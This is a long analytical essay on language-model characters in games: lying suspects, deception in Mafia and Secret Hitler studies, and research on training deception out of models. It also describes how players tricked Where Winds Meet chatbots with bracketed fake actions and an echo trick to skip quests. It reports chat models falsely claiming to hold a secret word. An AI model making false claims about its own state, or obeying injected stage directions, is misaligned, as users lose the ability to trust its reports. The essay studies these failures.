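Rahmati and Zhao built part of this bookkeeping into their interrogation game. Each statement in the suspect's tree has a flag for whether it is true in the story and a list of the other statements it contradicts. The author writes the lies in advance, alongside the facts. For example, the suspect claims not to know the victim, which contradicts a detail about the kidnapping that he later admits. A game in which the liar improvises details would also have to record those details, such as the low lamp in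 Iris's office.

The rule for when a character gives up a lie is easy to get wrong. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025) describes *The Interview*, a detective game in which the player questions suspects aloud and GPT-4o answers. Sarah is the killer, and she has manipulated her lover Mark into confessing falsely. Mark's file lists phrases that change his behavior. "Sarah did it" makes him defensive, and "we know Sarah's role" makes him highly cooperative. A player who has found no evidence can still trigger either change by guessing.

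For Iris, the engine could tie each change of story to evidence in its own records:

1. Until the detective shows her the label, she was in her office and says as little as possible about coats.
2. Once he shows her the label, she admits that the coat is hers and says she left it in the hall, where anyone could have taken it.
3. Once he can show that neither Tom nor Ruth was in the greenhouse, she confesses in lines that a writer composed.

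This plan also limits what Iris may say at the start. If she claims early that the coat was locked in her wardrobe, she can't later fall back on saying it was in the hall. The author therefore has to write all her fallback stories in advance and give her model a short list of things never to claim.

### Do models lie well in party games?

Nobody appears to have tested a character with all four parts in place. The nearest evidence comes from games in which some players must lie about their secret roles. In O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023), players look for a key to escape from a house while one of them kills the others, and the survivors discuss each murder and vote. More advanced models did better as the killer than less advanced ones in 18 of 24 comparisons. A 2024 study of Jubensha, a Chinese murder-mystery party game, and the 2025 MIRAGE benchmark are closer to the Hale household because every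 player has a scripted part. However, they mainly measured how well models investigate, reason about clues and follow their scripts, not how long a murderer can keep up a false story.

Two studies from 2026 measured how well liars stay hidden, and their results seem to disagree. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used Mafia, the game Werewolf is based on. Two of the ten players are mafia. Each day everyone talks and votes one player out, and each night the mafia kill somebody. GPT-4o played all ten roles in 35 games, with each player free to speak or wait at any moment. The study compared these with 28 games that people had played online. GPT-4 Turbo read each transcript up to the end of a given day, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named two suspects. The table shows how often at least one of the two was mafia.

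| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Day 4 (9 and 8 games) | 78% | 62.5% |
| All days together | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

Kao and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that models deceive better than people. Overall, there were 58 correct answers out of 111 for the models and 51 out of 87 for the humans, and a gap that size would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Even this estimate favors their conclusion, because it treats four readings of one game as four separate games. The order reverses on day 4, but too few games lasted that long for this to mean much either.

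The GPT-4o transcripts were also much longer than the human ones. An average GPT-4o game had 269 messages of 110 words, or roughly 30,000 words, while an average human game had 73 messages of six words, or about 430. Kao and colleagues considered whether this length had made the detector less accurate, but rejected the idea because the detector's accuracy rose as it read more days of a game. But later days also contain more votes and deaths, which could have raised its accuracy even if the extra text lowered it.

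A liar may also be harder to spot when the same model plays the other characters. In the Werewolf games of *Helmsman of the Masses* (2024), every human participant said it was easy to recognize the players controlled by models, because they kept urging others to share information and did little analysis of their own. If honest and dishonest models both talk like this, recognizing a model doesn't help anyone find the werewolf. GPT-4o's mafia hid among eight other copies of GPT-4o, and Iris would be in the same position if one model played all three suspects.

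Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, reached a much less favorable conclusion using Secret Hitler. In the five-player version, the secret roles are three liberals, one fascist and Hitler. Each round, the group votes on a president and chancellor. The president secretly draws three policy cards, discards one and passes the other two to the chancellor, who plays one face up. A chancellor who plays a fascist card can claim to have received only fascist cards. The fascist team wins if six fascist policies are played, or if the group elects Hitler chancellor after three have been played.

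Each of five open models played at least 100 games against four simple bots, which kept track of how far they trusted each player.

| Player | Won as the fascist | Won as Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 85% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48% | 86% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 59% | 97% |
| Experienced humans, playing each other | 58% | 55% |

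Bauer attributes the difference between the roles to what each demands. Hitler should behave like the most agreeable liberal at the table, and training has already made models agreeable. The fascist has to steer votes and mislead people about cards. Iris's part is more like Hitler's if she only has to seem like a helpful steward, but more like the fascist's if the author wants her to frame Tom.

The claim that models expose themselves comes from a separate measurement. After every round, Llama 3.3 70B read the player's messages and moves and guessed the hidden role, with more correct guesses as the game went on. The reasoning models, Qwen3 and R1 Distill, hid their roles less well than Llama did, partly because their private reasoning sometimes leaked into the public chat, for instance when it ran out of space before the marker that should have ended it. A game could prevent that kind of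 leak by discarding any reply with unfinished reasoning.

Spillage can't be the only problem with reasoning, though. In another test, Llama's win rate as the fascist fell from 55% to 32% when it wrote out its thoughts before each move but not before speaking. Bauer suggests that the model may have confused itself by overthinking, but the test can't confirm this.

### Why the two studies disagree

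Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Kao and colleagues compared models with people, but Bauer's guessing test compared models only with each other, so it doesn't show that people would have stayed hidden longer. The test also counts a guess of "unknown" as a successful deception, which rewards a player who hardly speaks.

In Bauer's other comparisons between models and people, games with models lasted about eight rounds, against 13 for humans, and the models approved between 55% and 95% of proposed governments, against 53% for humans. But most of the human games had seven experienced players, while the models played five-player games against bots, so the different setups may explain some of the gap.

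The models differed too. GPT-4o is a commercial model from 2024, while Bauer tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Nobody ran the same model through both games, so we can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the model and how much from the rules. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026.

The studies do agree that lies become easier to detect as a game goes on. The detector's success with GPT-4o's mafia rose from 31% after one day to 69% after three, and the fascists in Secret Hitler also became easier to identify in later rounds. Each vote or card gives a reader more to compare with what the liar said. An evening of questions gives the detective even more to compare, so a model that can fool people for a few minutes may not be able to do so all evening without the records described above.

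### Does safety training make models poor villains?

Companies train their models to be honest and helpful, which might make it difficult to play Iris at all. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, with instructions to play the part as an expert actor. A language model then listed everything that was out of character and graded each fault from 1 to 5. The score was

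*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the grades, *M* is the worst single grade and *T* is the number of lines the character spoke. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

The total drop of 0.59 is modest. Each additional fault of the mildest grade lowers the score by about 0.5, so if heroes and villains speak equally often, a villain makes roughly one more small slip per scene. The choice of model matters just as much, since the best model at playing villains, GLM-4.6, scored 2.96 and the worst, Qwen3 Max, scored 2.33. Most of the drop occurs between good characters and selfish ones, and scores fall only a little further for evil ones. This is a problem for mysteries, which have many selfish characters.

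In one example close to what Iris has to do, two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel meet outside a tower, and one tries to charm her way in. GLM-4.6 wrote a battle of wits with "calculated smiles and subtle provocations". Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, wrote a shouting match in which one ruler gave away the location of a key and the other began shoving. If Iris lost her temper when she needed to lie smoothly, she would be unpleasant enough for a murderer but useless as one.

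Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they had no versions of the models from before that training to compare. Their breakdown by personality trait only partly supports this explanation. "Deceitful" villains had a higher average penalty than most, at 3.54. But "manipulative" villains averaged 3.39, slightly less than the 3.43 for "loyal" heroes, even though loyalty hardly conflicts with being a helpful assistant. The judge was also a language model and might have trouble recognizing a good liar.

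*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tests this more directly. It describes several ways of training deception out of two reasoning models, QwQ and R1. To see what else the training had removed, the researchers gave the models 30 harmless secrets to keep in character, such as surprise parties, embargoed business news and game spoilers. Each model had two attempts at each secret and failed only if both went wrong. Before training, each model failed on two of the 30 secrets.

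After one kind of training, each model had 28 failures, usually because it dropped the role. For example, when asked to play a friend who was in on the secret, a model answered as an assistant, with disclaimers, and listed the secret among the "possibilities". With an extra component in the training, the models stayed in character more often but then added a comment that revealed the secret, such as "This response avoids confirming the party". With a different method, PACT, QwQ had two failures and R1 had five.

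Training against deception can therefore ruin a character, but it doesn't have to. The test resembles Tom's job more than Iris's, because keeping quiet about a party is easier than defending a false alibi for an evening.

### What the player makes of a false statement

The detective hears three false statements that look the same on the screen. Ruth is honestly mistaken when she says the coat was Tom's, Iris is lying when she says she was in her office, and Tom's statement that the body was in the library is a model hallucination.

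Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lies, Deceit, and Hallucinations*, asked 29 players of *AlphaBetaCity*, a game made for the study, how they interpreted its characters' falsehoods. Human writers had composed some of these as deliberate lies, and a language model had hallucinated others, which the researchers approved and left in the script. When a falsehood seemed intentional, players usually explained it by the story or the gameplay. When it seemed unintentional, it generally didn't fit how they thought the game worked, and they found no meaning in it. Because their response depended on whether they saw an intention, players can dismiss a well-written lie as a bug or take a hallucination for a clue.

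*When AI Deceives* (2026) likewise separates the deception designers intend from the deception players perceive. It adds that players who feel deceived may become angry or lose trust, even if the designer thought the trick was minor.

Players are unlikely to be able to tell a character's lies from errors by how it talks. *The Traitors* (2025) cites meta-analyses in which people detect lies only slightly better than chance, partly because they assume that others are honest. In typed dialogue, players also can't hear a voice or see a face. A careful player will instead look for contradictions, but these are good evidence of lying only if the character rarely contradicts itself by accident.

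Suppose the guilty suspect has a 30% chance of making an intended slip during an interview, and every suspect has a chance *h* of contradicting themselves by accident. With three equally likely suspects,

P( guilty | contradiction ) = *g* / (*g* + 2*h*), where *g* = 1 − 0.7(1 − *h*)

A suspect caught in a contradiction is guilty 89% of the time if *h* is 2%, and 46% of the time if *h* is 30%. At the 17.8% rate of serious hallucinations in Rahmati and Zhao's uncontrolled version, a suspect has an 86% chance of producing at least one within ten replies. If each of those showed up as a contradiction, catching a suspect in one, as detective stories teach people to do, would raise the detective's estimate that the suspect is guilty only from 33% to 34%.

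Players notice such breakdowns. Ten people played *The Interview* with two sets of prompts, one of which described the characters and their limits in far more detail. They reported no consistent improvement with the detailed prompts and reacted mainly to visible faults such as delays and contradictions. Rahmati and Zhao describe a similar problem in *Vaudeville*, a commercial mystery game. Players can press its characters into contradicting established facts, and then can't tell a real clue from a hallucination.

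### Making lies recognizable

The most promising remedy is to separate what characters say from what the game guarantees. Characters may say anything, but only the engine presents physical evidence, in human-written text that the player is told is never false. Similarly, in Secret Hitler, everyone can see which policy the chancellor played, so players can lie only about the cards nobody else saw.

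In the Hale mystery, the detective's notebook would have cards for the tailor's label, the wine dealer's receipt for the stolen bottles, and the accounts book, whose last entry is from the afternoon. When Iris says she was working on the accounts until ten, the detective can compare her statement with the book and see that she is lying. When Tom says the body was in the library, the detective can check the card for the crime scene. He may still wonder why Tom said it, but he won't search the library for blood.

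The engine has to keep what characters say separate from evidence. If Iris says, "Here, look, I made an entry at nine", the model has invented evidence in her favor. The game should treat the sentence as another claim and show the real page. Otherwise the player again has to rely on the model's text.

Rahmati and Zhao's second safeguard is a contradiction board that shows only statements from the author's tree, so players can't mistake an improvised falsehood for the contradiction that solves the stage. The suspect's scripted surrender then confirms that the slip was intentional. Improvised falsehoods still remain in the conversation, so they can waste the player's time before the surrender.

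Honest mistakes need different treatment, and the simplest is to have characters explain how they know things. If Ruth says "It was Tom's coat," it sounds like either a fact or a lie, but if she says "I saw a green coat from the garden, and Tom has one like it," the detective can work out how she could be honestly mistaken.

A stored cover story may also help players test a statement by asking again. Iris will repeat her alibi because the game sends it to the model on every turn, whereas Tom might well change his answer and say the body was in the greenhouse. Players would need to know that a changed answer from Iris might be the slip they are looking for, while one from Tom means nothing. The game can mark that difference only by recording intended slips as evidence.

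It isn't clear how much players would appreciate any of this. In Rahmati and Zhao's study, players with the board were not significantly more likely to see contradictions as deliberate puzzles, though a test that small could easily have missed a real benefit. Tighter control may also make liars duller. When Figueiredo and Elumeze gave their characters a stricter structure, a language model judge rated the senior detective who hands out the facts as more consistent, but the two suspects as less believable. An author could therefore reserve the strictest controls for the evidence and the few claims that matter to the solution, and let Iris improvise about details like the lamp.

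## What happened when such characters were released to players?

When a game's characters can improvise, its developers have to decide which of the player's claims the code will verify. *Where Winds Meet*, released in November 2025, apparently did not verify claims that a task was complete. Players could type in brackets that they had finished a task, and the character would thank them and hand over the reward.

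### Where Winds Meet

*Where Winds Meet*, developed by Everstone Studio and published by NetEase, is a free martial-arts role-playing game set in 10th-century China. Around 190,000 people were playing at once on Steam when PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* appeared. Most of the characters speak scripted lines, but a few hundred are chatbots that players can type or talk to. GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?* (2025) reports that the chatbots don't affect the main story.

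To befriend one of the AI chat characters in *Where Winds Meet*, the player has to bring the conversation to a particular result, which All Things How's players' guide *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners* calls a win condition. Zhao Dali, a guard, believes he will never find a wife, and the player has to persuade him that he has a chance. Li Laizuo, an officer who trusts only his own vision, has to agree to carry out orders that weren't his idea. The language model writes the replies, and a hidden check determines whether the player has succeeded. Success raises the character's friendship rank, and the character then sends the player small gifts every week. Zhao's gifts include a card that adds one point of Musicality, and Li's include a book that adds one point of Intelligence.

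Other characters gave players errands, such as hiding some treasure, finding a missing item, or returning with more experience of the world, according to PCGamesN. Players soon found two ways to skip the errands.

Characters in *Where Winds Meet* describe their actions in brackets, as in "(stops training, looks at you)", and players discovered that they could do the same. If a player wrote in brackets that they had done what the character wanted, the character treated it as done, according to GamesRadar+'s *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests*. One player gave a character an imaginary cat to see what would happen.

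The second is the "Solid Snake method", named after the hero of the *Metal Gear* games, who is known for repeating people's last few words as a question. If a character says "Find the buried treasure chest", the player replies "The buried treasure chest?" and keeps doing this until the character expresses gratitude and ends the conversation. Outlook Respawn's *Where Winds Meet AI exploit lets players skip quests* describes how a Reddit user called Hakkix made the trick popular by using it on a character named Barn Rat.

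### What the game failed to check

Everstone doesn't appear to have published how its check works, so any explanation has to rely on the characters' behavior. The brackets probably work because the player's stage directions look exactly like the character's. Nothing in the conversation marks one as an event and the other as a claim. The echo trick is harder to explain. If the check detects signs such as thanks and a farewell, a character trying to end a circular conversation might trigger it by accident, but this is a guess.

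In both cases, the game seems to look for the answer in the conversation. Whether that is a mistake depends on the task.

| Task | What would show that the player has done it | Where the game should look |
|---|---|---|
| Give Zhao Dali hope | He says he will keep trying | The conversation |
| Make Li Laizuo accept an order | He agrees to it | The conversation |
| Bring back a missing item | The player has the item | The player's possessions |
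| Return with more experience | The player has progressed | The player's statistics |

Persuading Zhao is a task that consists of talking, so only the conversation can show whether the player has done it. The other kind of task needs a second condition:

give the reward if (the conversation reached its goal) and (the game's records show the task is done)

The character could still thank a player who hands over an imaginary item, but no gift would arrive. If the item doesn't exist anywhere in the game, the task itself is badly designed, because a player can complete it only by claiming to have done so.

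Intra's method of rewriting input would also help. It would turn "(hands over the treasure)" into an attempt to hand over the treasure, and the code would find that the player has none. The Hale mystery needs the same check. If the detective types "(shows Iris the tailor's label)" before he has found the label, the engine must first look for it in his notebook, or Iris will change her story in response to evidence he doesn't have.

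The check may also miss players who succeed honestly. In RPGFan's *Why We Don't Want LLMs in RPGs*, the critic Pete Leavitt describes encouraging Zhao Dali, who replied that he would hold on to hope. Going by the guide's description, this should have met the condition and closed the chat. Instead, Zhao kept asking why Leavitt was in such a hurry to leave, until Leavitt quit. Leavitt doesn't mention whether he had gained a friend, and he paraphrased slightly, so his account is only weak evidence of this kind of failure.

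The same conversation plainly contradicts the world state. Leavitt said he was leaving to take part in a martial arts tournament, and Zhao asked what kind. The tournament was taking place ten feet away from them. The model probably never received that fact. A filter by location, like the one in Smallville, would have supplied it.

Players caused some contradictions by telling characters false things. One player convinced Zhao that they had a child together, then that the child had died at 25. Other characters recommended ketchup, although tomatoes reached China only in the 16th century. All Things How describes one who suggested deep-fried potatoes with ketchup and then added that ketchup didn't exist yet, so the model had the relevant knowledge but used it too late.

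The chatbots can also start fights. Fu Lubao demands the player's treasure and attacks if the player insults and refuses him, and Li Laizuo may attack mid-conversation. Players can undo a character's hostility by returning to the login screen. A reset button clears the chat and lets players try again as often as they like, but it also means that a character can forget a conversation the player remembers.

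After release, Everstone worked on other problems. MP1st's *Where Winds Meet Upcoming Fixes and Features Outlined* reports a fix for players the game had connected to distant servers. MeinMMO's *Developers of Where Winds Meet face the players’ questions* (2025) lists promises of fewer crashes and better translation, including clearer puzzle descriptions. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have reported a fix for either trick.

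The game had still passed 100 million players by August 2026, according to *NetEase's Where Winds Meet tops 100M players worldwide* (Takahashi, 2026). That figure doesn't show that players liked the chatbots, which they can ignore, but some clearly did. *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* (Wccftech, 2025) praised the "hilarious interactions" they led to. The failures did little harm because the model controlled so little of the game. A player who cheats Barn Rat gains a few gifts, whereas a detective who cheated Iris the same way would skip the whole mystery.

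### How much other games let the model change

Other studios have given the model different amounts of authority, from voicing a character to controlling the whole story. The table is ordered roughly from least authority to most.

| Game or demonstration | What the model can change | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| *Vaudeville* and *Verbal Verdict* | What suspects say | *Vaudeville* is a commercial game; *Verbal Verdict* had a free demo while in development |
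| Ubisoft's NEO NPC project | What characters say, within outcomes that designers planned | Demonstrated to the press in 2024 |
| Nvidia's mechanic in *Mecha BREAK* | Settings such as a machine's color | Demonstrated in 2024 |
| *Where Winds Meet* | Friendship, small gifts, whether a character attacks | Over 100 million players by August 2026 |
| *Starship Troopers: Extermination* and *PUBG Ally* | What computer-controlled teammates do | Presented in November 2026, with *PUBG Ally* already live |
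| *Retail Mage* | Objects in a shop and how customers behave | Playable in September 2024 |
| *Hidden Door* | Almost everything in the story | First public release in August 2025 |

A model that can only talk can still ruin a mystery, because the player's main task is to decide what to believe. The contradictions in *Vaudeville* made that much harder. *Verbal Verdict* is also built around questioning suspects about anything. 404 Media found that the suspects answered coherently "most of the time", and the demo persuaded its reviewer, who was skeptical of chatbots generally, that the technology could make games more fun. But a detective needs more than coherent answers, since a coherent claim, like Tom's about the library, can still be false.

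A character's dialogue can also cause problems unrelated to the world state. In May 2025, *Fortnite* players got a chatbot version of Darth Vader to swear in the voice of the late James Earl Jones. A fact ledger wouldn't have prevented this, because the problem was his language, not the accuracy of his statements.

The large demonstrations of 2024 tightly constrained the model. In Ubisoft's project, according to the company's account on TechPowerUp, a writer invents the character, and a data scientist uses guardrails, analysis of the player's input, and written instructions to make the model behave like it. Sumability's *AI Chatbots Show Promise, But Game Design Still Key for Meaningful Experiences* (2024) summarizes a journalist's session with demos from Ubisoft and Inworld, a company that sells character software. The conversations felt natural, but all had to lead to one of a few outcomes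 designed by the developers. Aftermath tried demos by Nvidia, Inworld, Convai and others and saw characters misunderstand people completely, including one that took a vicious insult as a compliment. If a planned outcome depends on whether the player was kind or cruel, such a mistake leads to the wrong outcome, even though writers scripted every line of it.

In the *Mecha BREAK* demonstration, the player asks a mechanic called Martel to repaint a war machine, a job that normally takes several menus. *Video game studios are powering up NPCs with AI* (Parvini, 2024) quotes Nvidia's argument that asking him is quicker. It is also fairly safe, since the model can only choose from settings the game already offers, and the player sees at once if the machine turns the wrong color.

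Two projects presented in November 2026 apply the same idea to teammates in shooting games. AI and Games Conference's *Brains on the Battlefield* (2026) describes Qualcomm's system for *Starship Troopers: Extermination*. The model uses the live game state to turn the player's spoken order into a plan for the squad, and the game's existing code handles the movement. Krafton's *PUBG Ally*, the subject of AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), is a teammate that talks and fights alongside real players. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves and give no error rates. A teammate is also a much easier role than a murder suspect, because it shares the player's goals, has no secrets to keep, and can be checked by looking when it says it is guarding a door.

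*Retail Mage* gives the model more freedom. Players run a magical furniture shop and can try anything with the stock, such as taking a chair apart or tearing a page from a book to write a customer a note. The customers look for objects and respond to each other, and some players have treated the game as a dating sim by flirting with them. Parvini, whose account relies on the game's makers, Jam & Tea Studios, doesn't mention any contradictions. There may have been some, but they wouldn't ruin a comedy about customer service, because the player isn't trying to work out what happened earlier.

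### A story with nothing behind it

*Hidden Door* puts players into stories based on existing books. Bicking (2025) reviewed it when it was first released to the public, playing an etiquette tutor in the world of *The Wizard of Oz*. He found that the game lacked ground truth, a problem he had warned about a month earlier.

His example is a treasure chest that the player can open or inspect for traps. Like the guard behind the library door in *AI Dungeon*, a trap exists only once the model has written it, so the player gains nothing by being careful.

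Goals worked the same way. After Bicking met a wealthy Munchkin called Boq, the game added the objective "Deal with Boq" and immediately marked it complete. He compares this to a child who claims to be thinking of a number and always says you guessed it, which is fun until you realize there is no number.

At one point, the game offered him the line "I have a plan, follow my lead." It didn't specify the plan, so he chose the line and later typed that he was carrying out his clever plan, which also succeeded. He wanted the model to write a one-sentence outcome with each choice, which would at least have required it to specify a plan.

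*Hidden Door* stored some facts on cards for characters, places, important objects and plot directions. One card recorded that Boq had become a rival. But during the opening chapter, the story kept moving him in and out of a car, so either no card recorded where he was or the model didn't use it.

The game also checked what players typed, but apparently for violence or tone rather than for consistency with the game world. It turned each typed action into a new set of choices. When Bicking tried to summon an ancient demon, the choices offered him a "mythical creature" instead, and when he tried to tear out a monster's heart, the game didn't allow it. Yet it allowed him to kill a giant slug with a salt shaker that he claimed always to carry. A filter for violence or tone can't detect an invented salt shaker, just as a friendship check that reads only the chat can't detect an invented cat.

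This is one critical review of a first release. Bicking, the reviewer, is a programmer who builds similar games, and he says many of the problems affect the whole genre. He thought a better model would help, and he recommended having the model write down where everyone is before each new passage. He also recommended starting with stories generated entirely in advance, so that the developers could judge the whole plot before making it respond to players.

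### Grand Theft Auto VI

*Grand Theft Auto VI*, the biggest release of November 2026, took the opposite approach. Its non-player characters (NPCs) speak in "barks", short prepared lines of dialogue (NPR, *How non-player characters in 'Grand Theft Auto VI'*, 2026). Rockstar, its studio, assigned a whole Los Angeles office to NPCs. The NPCs have over 600,000 animations, compared with 55,000 in the previous game, according to GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6's hand-crafted NPCs have over 600,000 animations*.

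Characters in GTAVI react through layers of systems that Rockstar built over more than a decade. In *Rockstar's Rob Nelson explains how GTAVI became a living world*, Takahashi (2026) gives the example of a player who gets impatient at a red light and hits another car. The driver might curse, or chase the player in a rage. The driver can't be wrong about the crash, because it is an event in the game's own simulation. The player also can't placate the driver by typing "(pays for the damage)", because the game has no text input for this.

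These characters are reliable, but players can't ask the driver where he was going, and few studios can afford an office full of people to make pedestrians convincing. The comparison also doesn't show that authored characters are better for a mystery, because a suspect has to answer questions. Limiting the Hale household to barks would bring back the restrictions of *Deadline*.

### What writers object to

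Many complaints about these characters have nothing to do with hidden state, and better engineering would answer only some of them.

The complaint about consistency is partly about testing. In a magazine feature carried by Readly (2024), Cook, a critic of Nvidia's demo, asked how a studio could check "an NPC that can talk about anything" for harmful or misleading replies. Brian Tanner, whose company Artificial Agency sells AI tools to game studios, told Parvini that scripts are hard to test too, because a writer can't easily foresee every outcome. Both are right, but Short could at least read every line of *Galatea* while testing it, whereas nobody can read everything a language model might write. Keeping the important facts in code leaves testers less to check, though they still have to check the prose.

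The complaint about authorship would remain even if the characters never made a mistake. hey.paris' *constraints are the point* argues that good game dialogue is efficient, with each line giving players just what they need, and that a character who will discuss anything doesn't do this. Leavitt objects to Zhao Dali for a similar reason. Zhao's loneliness charmed him at first, but he found no real character underneath, and telling Zhao about the tournament wouldn't have changed that.

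Developers reply that they want a different kind of play, not a replacement for good scenes. Michael Yichao, a cofounder of Jam & Tea, agrees that endless dialogue is worthless by itself and calls content without meaning "just endless noise". But he argues that a responsive world can accommodate whatever players invent. The writer on Ubisoft's project said that for the first time in her life she could have a conversation with a character she had created. Warren Spector, who made the influential game *Deus Ex*, was also hopeful about such characters, though he admitted that unlimited conversation might not give players more influence over the game.

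In *An actually interesting and actually existing game that uses LLM technology*, Buckenham suggests judging case by case whether a model suits a game. The game discussed there uses a model to fill an imitation social media feed. This works because models are good at producing plausible text that isn't worth reading closely, which is what a social feed needs. A murder mystery is close to the worst possible match because players read every sentence for clues.

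The third complaint is about labor. Meghna Jayanth, a narrative designer who worked on *80 Days*, said in the same feature as Cook that Nvidia's approach "fundamentally devalues and misunderstands creative labour". Leavitt expects studios to use it to lay off writers and wants workers to organize for better conditions. Carl Kwoh, Jam & Tea's chief executive, says that AI should work alongside creators and not replace them, but his studio is small and larger ones may not do the same. In an industry survey from January 2024, about four in five developers had concerns about the ethics of AI, though nearly half said their workplace was using it.

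Jayanth also called the technology expensive and energy-intensive. Unless a model runs on the player's own machine, its cost grows with the audience, while a script's does not. Authored worlds can be expensive too, as Rockstar's decade of work shows, but a writer may still cost less for a small cast with a limited number of topics.

### What studios decided in 2026

Studios differ on whether to use AI. Early in the year, the game designer Suda51 said that NetEase had told its studios not to use AI at all. NetEase denied this, according to TechRaptor's *No, NetEase Isn't Ditching Generative AI*. FRVR's *NetEase Games has not banned Generative AI for developers, despite reports* adds that the *Where Winds Meet* team confirmed it was using the technology, for instance to turn players' portraits into characters' faces. S-Game, in which NetEase owns a stake, is making *Phantom Blade Zero* without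 AI on the principle that "human artistry is the value itself", according to PCGamesN's *Phantom Blade Zero isn't using AI*.

In September, an executive at Saber Interactive predicted that the technology would eventually produce a great game of its own. Maddison (2026) doubted this in *I’m mildly horrified by the idea of 'the Half-Life 2 of AI'*.

Players should at least find it easier to know what they are buying. GamingBolt noticed that the Steam page for *Where Winds Meet* didn't mention AI-generated content at release. Steam revised its disclosure rules in January 2026. TagTeam's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* says they cover AI content in a game's marketing and anything AI-generated that players encounter in the finished game. A chatbot suspect would clearly count, but the studio wouldn't have to disclose whether the suspect's statements are tied to any facts, which a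 player solving the case would most want to know.

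## What do these failures show about honesty in AI systems?

A player may wonder whether a suspect's statements are tied to any facts, and the same question matters for AI assistants. But a false sentence in a game can come from the character, the model that plays it, or the company that offers the game.

| Sentence | Speaker | Who could be deceived about the real world? |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in my office with the accounts." | Iris | Nobody, because the player knows that she is fictional and may be lying |
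| "I've thought of a word." | The model | The player, if there is no word |
| "Every case can be solved from the clues." | The company, on its store page | The buyer, if the game changes the culprit during play |

Iris's denial is a lie only inside the story. The second sentence is a claim by the model about itself, and in the Hangman tests chat models made that claim without having stored any word. The player relies on the claim, but calling it a lie may go too far. A liar knows that what they say is false, and the tests don't show that the models represented their own claim as false.

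Such a claim can also matter outside games. Baldelli and colleagues designed their diagnosis task around a medical student who practices on a simulated patient. If the model hasn't settled on a disease, the patient's symptoms may not fit any single illness, and the student has no way to notice.

### When a player sincerely asks

If the detective types, "Are you an AI?", Iris might answer, "I'm sure I don't know what you mean, sir." That is a good line if the player is teasing her, but if the player really wants to know, the model has used Iris to mislead a real person about whether they are talking to an AI.

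In a single-player mystery, few people would need to ask whether a character is an AI. Players of *Where Winds Meet* have more reason to ask, because the game mixes chatbots with human players and its Steam page didn't mention AI-generated content at release.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions but not to role-play that the user has set up, so Claude can play Iris and deny the murder. A business that builds on Claude can also give it another name and personality. But one rule, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while it is playing a different AI.

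OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, also allows fiction. A model that invents government statistics for a satirical article at a user's request isn't lying, because the user can't reasonably expect them to be true. Outside fiction, the default is that the model must not mislead anyone, but an explicit instruction can override this. In OpenAI's example, a developer names its bot Fred and wants to hide that it runs on GPT-4. If a user asks about this, the approved answer is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI warns the developer that misleading people this way may break its usage policies, but doesn't expect the model to police that.

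The two companies therefore differ most on how a character should answer a player who sincerely asks whether it is an AI. Anthropic does not let Claude deny it, whatever the developer wants. OpenAI's section on lying has no fixed rule about this, so, read literally, it would let a studio order Iris to insist that she is human. Anthropic also lets Claude decline to name the model behind a product, but not deny that it is Claude.

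They differ on confidential instructions as well. When a straight answer would reveal protected information, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

good answer > refusal > lie of omission > lie of commission > revealing the information

Lies are on the list because a refusal, like Tom's evasiveness, can give a secret away. In OpenAI's example, a confidential instruction bans the word "delve", and a user asks whether the model recognizes the phrase "Never use the word". If the model refuses only when a guess is right, its refusal confirms the guess, and the user can reconstruct the instruction one word at a time. The model should answer as if it had never seen the phrase, and if the user demands a yes or no, it should answer no. OpenAI permits such lies only for information explicitly marked as confidential, so a studio that wants this protection has to mark the solution as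 confidential.

OpenAI replaced that edition in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the new edition, which is organized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Explicit instructions can still override rules at the level where the 2025 edition placed its ban on lying.

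Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* page says that Claude may fall short of the document's ideals, and OpenAI made a similar admission in 2025. A studio can avoid depending on the model's judgment by adding a button, outside the story, that opens a human-written explanation that a language model voices the characters. Iris could then stay puzzled by the question.

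### Three parallels with assistants

An assistant that misuses a term defined on page 3 of a long contract makes the same kind of mistake as the NCP-Bench narrator that put Captain Dallas in a doorway. In both cases, the model can read the fact and still contradicts it. This matters for honesty because a model that has been given the truth may still say something false. But the mistake isn't dishonest, since the model gains nothing by it and would make it whoever was listening. Error rates from games don't carry over to assistants, because a game's facts are new to the model and may conflict with its training, while training usually supports the facts that people ask an assistant about.

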